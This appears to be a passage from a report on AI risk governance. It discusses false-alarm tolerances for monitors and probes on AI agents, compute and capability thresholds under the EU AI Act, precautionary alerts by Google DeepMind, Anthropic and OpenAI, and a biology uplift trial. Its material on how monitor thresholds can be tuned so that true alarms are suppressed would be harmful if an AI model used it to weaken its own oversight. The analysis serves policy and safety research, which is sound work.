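### Written tolerances and regular recalibration

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations write down how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and record how many occur. It also proposes that they recalibrate their thresholds at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after every major change, including a new version of the model or its safety filters. Organisations would log each recalibration and check that it worked.

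The proposal does not suggest any numbers or say what unit to count in. A written tolerance of 5% would be little use without a unit, because Raghav's probe had a false-alarm rate close to 5% for calls but flagged 59% of harmless episodes. Misses are harder to record than false alarms because somebody has to discover them first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3%, so a developer that counted only what its monitors found would have missed those incidents.

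Recalibrating after each update is a sensible response to the failures that Gao and Raghav found, but a new model has different activations, so a probe may need retraining as well as a new threshold. Each new threshold also needs its own harmless tasks, at least 59 for a 5% limit on false alarms. Every recalibration adds another chance of error. If twelve monthly thresholds are each set on separate data with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could be as high as 46%.

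Developers have to recalibrate the threshold on tasks that somebody has confirmed as harmless. If a new model misbehaves more often, alerts will increase, and a developer that raised the threshold until the number of alerts returned to normal would remove true alarms along with the false ones.

Sidhu and colleagues would let organisations merge duplicates and rank alerts by priority to keep the number of alerts manageable. They would require that auditors can inspect the rules for suppressing alerts, and would forbid rules that hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. Such rules need testing, because silencing repeat alerts for eight hours in the sepsis case also suppressed some of the correct ones.

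## Test scores and training compute as warning signs of dangerous AI models

A monitor on an AI agent can raise an alert only once the agent is running. Developers and governments also want a warning earlier, while a company is deciding how to protect a new model or whether to release it. Nobody has misused the model by then, so the warning has to come from measurements of the model itself, mainly the amount of computing used to train it and its scores on tests of dangerous skills.

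### From computing power to harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for the model's abilities, and those abilities as a proxy for risk. Compute is used this way because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Developers cannot observe a dangerous ability directly, so in practice they rely on a third proxy, test scores, to infer it.

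| Measure | Stands in for | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | General ability | Roughly known before training | Better methods get more ability from less compute |
| Test scores | Dangerous ability | Once there is a model to test | Tests leave out parts of the real task, or testers fail to bring out what the model can do |
| Dangerous ability | Harm | Only through tests | Harm also depends on attackers' access and intentions, and on society's defences |

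Each link in the chain from compute to ability to harm adds error. Suppose compute has a correlation of 0.8 with ability, and ability has a correlation of 0.5 with harm, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If compute is related to harm only through ability, its correlation with harm is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

Compute is still useful because it is easy to measure and a developer can forecast it early. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Suppose companies release 1,000 models a year, five of them dangerous, and it takes a month to test one thoroughly. A compute threshold that flags 50 models, including four of the dangerous ones, has a false alarm ratio of 92%. But each false alarm takes only a month to test, and the filter saves 950 months of testing overall, although nobody tests the fifth dangerous model.

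Koessler and colleagues recommend ability as the main trigger for adding safeguards or pausing, because it is a better proxy for risk. The ideal trigger would be risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this, so Koessler and colleagues would use limits on risk mainly to help decide where to set the ability thresholds.

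They also observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model cannot access it.

### The EU's line of 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a first filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches or exceeds the most advanced models if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model then counts as having "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm.

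*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses two ways to measure compute. The first is based on the size of the model and is commonly approximated by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of training data comes out just over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The second is based on the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

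The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models that reach the threshold lose some of their exemptions.

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a higher threshold than the EU's, at 10²⁶ operations, and required less of developers, mainly notification, security details and test results. The EU has therefore accepted more false alarms, and each one creates more work for the provider.

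The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains how a provider can contest a classification it considers a false alarm. The provider can submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof and has to comply while it waits for a decision.

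The Commission can also correct a miss by designating a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. False alarms are probably easier to correct than misses, because a provider that considers its classification unnecessary has reason to object, whereas the Commission may never hear of a dangerous model below the threshold.

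The research organisation Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend using this threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If 20 is the right number, 81% to 93% of the forecast models would be false alarms.

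The compute threshold can also miss capable models. Erben and colleagues report that ability is now less closely linked to the compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest phase of training. Newer models gain ability from training data written by other models and from reasoning longer before they answer, which uses compute when the model is run rather than when it is trained. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was more capable. Both may be well above the EU's threshold, so this is not a known case of that threshold missing a model, but a threshold set between the two would have flagged only the weaker model.

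Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill halves every year, a skill that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, a quarter of the threshold. A fixed threshold meant to catch that skill therefore misses more models over time. It also flags too many models if its purpose is to identify only the leading ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the second problem but worsen the first.

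The Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold does not appear to have changed since. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe.

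The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases ask it to restrict or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the Commission sent in late August. Some covered the security and monitoring of models, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data.

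Enforcement of the compute threshold depends largely on companies' own reports. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. Erben and colleagues add that the Act's term "cumulative" compute needs clarifying, for example when one model helps to train another. The counting method could determine whether a provider near the threshold crosses it.

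### Google DeepMind's early warning

A threshold based on ability can trigger an alert too late if models improve between tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which it thinks a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards.

Suppose the critical level corresponds to a test score of 80, the company tests its models every three months, and scores rise by at most 12 points in that time. An alert set at 68 would always fire at least one test before a model reached the critical level. A lower threshold would allow more time to prepare, but the alert would also fire for more models whose successors take years to reach the critical level.

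In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind reported that the model had not reached the critical level but that later versions might do so within the next few months, and that the company was speeding up its work on safeguards. It later reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, were also above the alert threshold and below the critical level.

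The 2025 alert was like a tornado watch that expired without a tornado, at least according to the company's own tests. It may still have been reasonable, because "might" could have meant a fairly small chance. Google DeepMind did not give a probability, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warning was too cautious. The alert also did little harm, because preparing safeguards early is useful even if the company needs them later than it expected.

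### What precautionary wording commits a developer to

Anthropic and OpenAI have also issued alerts about models before establishing that the models were dangerous. The alerts differ in how much the developer claims to know.

| Model and date | Wording | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out a need for ASL-3 protections | Activated them as a precaution |
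| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Met CB-1 but fell short of CB-2 | Added protections against both kinds of risk |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Applied the safeguards for High |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Limited full cyber abilities to a small group |

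AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections Anthropic uses against theft of a model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic activated them for Claude Opus 4, it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The company kept the option of relaxing the protections after further tests.

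Anthropic reached firmer findings in 2026, concluding that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 met CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for new ones. It still took protective measures against both kinds of risk, including broadly blocking biology requests on Fable. A reader who knew only that the models fell short of CB-2 would have expected weaker safeguards.

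OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. OpenAI can treat a model as High as a precaution, without a definite finding, and must then apply the same safeguards. It first did this in July 2025, for the biological abilities of ChatGPT agent. Users would notice no difference between the two kinds of rating, but the precautionary kind is harder to check afterwards. If tests later showed that the model was below High, OpenAI could reply that it had never claimed the model was High.

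"Cannot rule out" describes the developer's evidence more than the model. The developer might use the phrase because tests revealed alarming skills, or because the tests were too weak to give an answer. Like "possible" in a weather warning, it leaves readers to guess the probability. Reuters' headline about Astra referred to a "possible critical cybersecurity risk", and Help Net Security's to "potential critical cyber capabilities". Both conveyed the uncertainty, but neither indicated whether the chance was nearer 5% or 50%.

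OpenAI replaced the phrase with a firm designation 25 days later and began a restricted release of Astra two days after that. People who followed the story could see that the first statement had been a provisional alert. The question was not resolved as quickly for Claude Opus 4.

### Whether the alerts have been false

An alert about a model can be false because the model lacks the dangerous ability, or because it has the ability but nobody uses it to do harm. The second kind of false alert is nearly impossible to confirm, because the safeguards may have prevented the harm, as a police visit might. Further tests can show whether the model has the ability. By that standard, OpenAI's August alert about Astra was correct, although OpenAI made that judgment itself.

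The best public evidence on the biology alerts of 2025 comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned access to either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

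The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
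| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Both sets of forecasts had implied that AI would more than double the success rate, but the AI group did slightly worse. There were only nine successes in total, so the trial could not rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the low success rate without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

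After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI. They estimated the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. These results matter because a real group could continue beyond the trial's eight weeks. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, so success in it was still far from making a dangerous virus.

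Participants could use Claude Opus 4, the model that had set off the ASL-3 alert, with its safety classifiers switched off. The trial is therefore directly relevant to that alert, but it does not show that the alert was a mistake. If the alert threshold had been a doubling of novices' success at a typical task, an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 would neither establish that AI had this effect nor rule it out. A developer that required proof of danger would not have issued an alert on this evidence. Anthropic had announced that it was issuing alerts unless it could rule out danger, and that rule would still have required one.

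The trial is stronger evidence against relying on test scores alone. The models had scored very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. But novices struggled to get accurate, specific answers from them, particularly about DNA sequences, and could not always tell when an answer was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An expert might have got much more out of the same models, so the gap between test scores and practical help may be widest for novices.

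The results also do not cover newer models. Most of the trial used models released before July 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst-case risk, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

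### Intermediate warning levels

A threshold such as CB-2 refers to something close to a complete weapon, and no responsible developer can directly test whether its model helps someone build one. The developer has to rely on partial evidence, such as written tests and trials of separate steps. It needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it has not, so even an honest developer will tend towards the second conclusion. It may add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did, but outsiders cannot predict when it will.

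One proposal would keep the high thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on a single obstacle becoming easier to overcome, judged by something the developer can observe, such as how long novices take to finish a step or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would announce in advance which result triggers which safeguard. Partial evidence would then count towards an alert, and a developer that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

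In Hong and colleagues' trial, a threshold based on completing the core tasks would not have triggered an alert, but an intermediate threshold based on AI users successfully growing cells at least five days sooner would have. It is less clear whether that alert would have been useful, because growing cells is a common laboratory skill and the AI group did no better at the whole sequence of tasks.

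Adding levels also causes more false alarms, as testing more inputs for drift does in a hospital. A developer could require several triggers to fire together, but it would be more likely to miss a model that removes one crucial obstacle. The lowest levels should therefore call for safeguards that take little effort, such as more testing or closer monitoring.

These proposals respond to the complaint that existing thresholds are too permissive. A model could help with most of the steps towards a weapon and still fall below a threshold that covers only the complete weapon. Companies also choose their own thresholds and tests, and Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk is acceptable. Intermediate levels would help only if they triggered real safeguards, since otherwise a company could record every alert and still release the model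 unchanged.

Koessler and colleagues' concern about ignoring likelihood suggests that some thresholds may be too strict. Settling the two complaints requires deciding how much extra risk is acceptable. Suppose 50 groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is about 0.5%. The threshold should be set at the point where a model makes success 1.2 times as likely if society will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points, or three times as likely if it will accept a full percentage point.

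The trial's estimate of 1.4 is above the first threshold, but its whole interval is below the second, so the same result could justify an alert under one threshold and not the other. This comparison is only an illustration, because the estimate is for single laboratory tasks rather than an attack. Koessler and colleagues argue that it is most legitimate for regulators, rather than companies, to choose the threshold.
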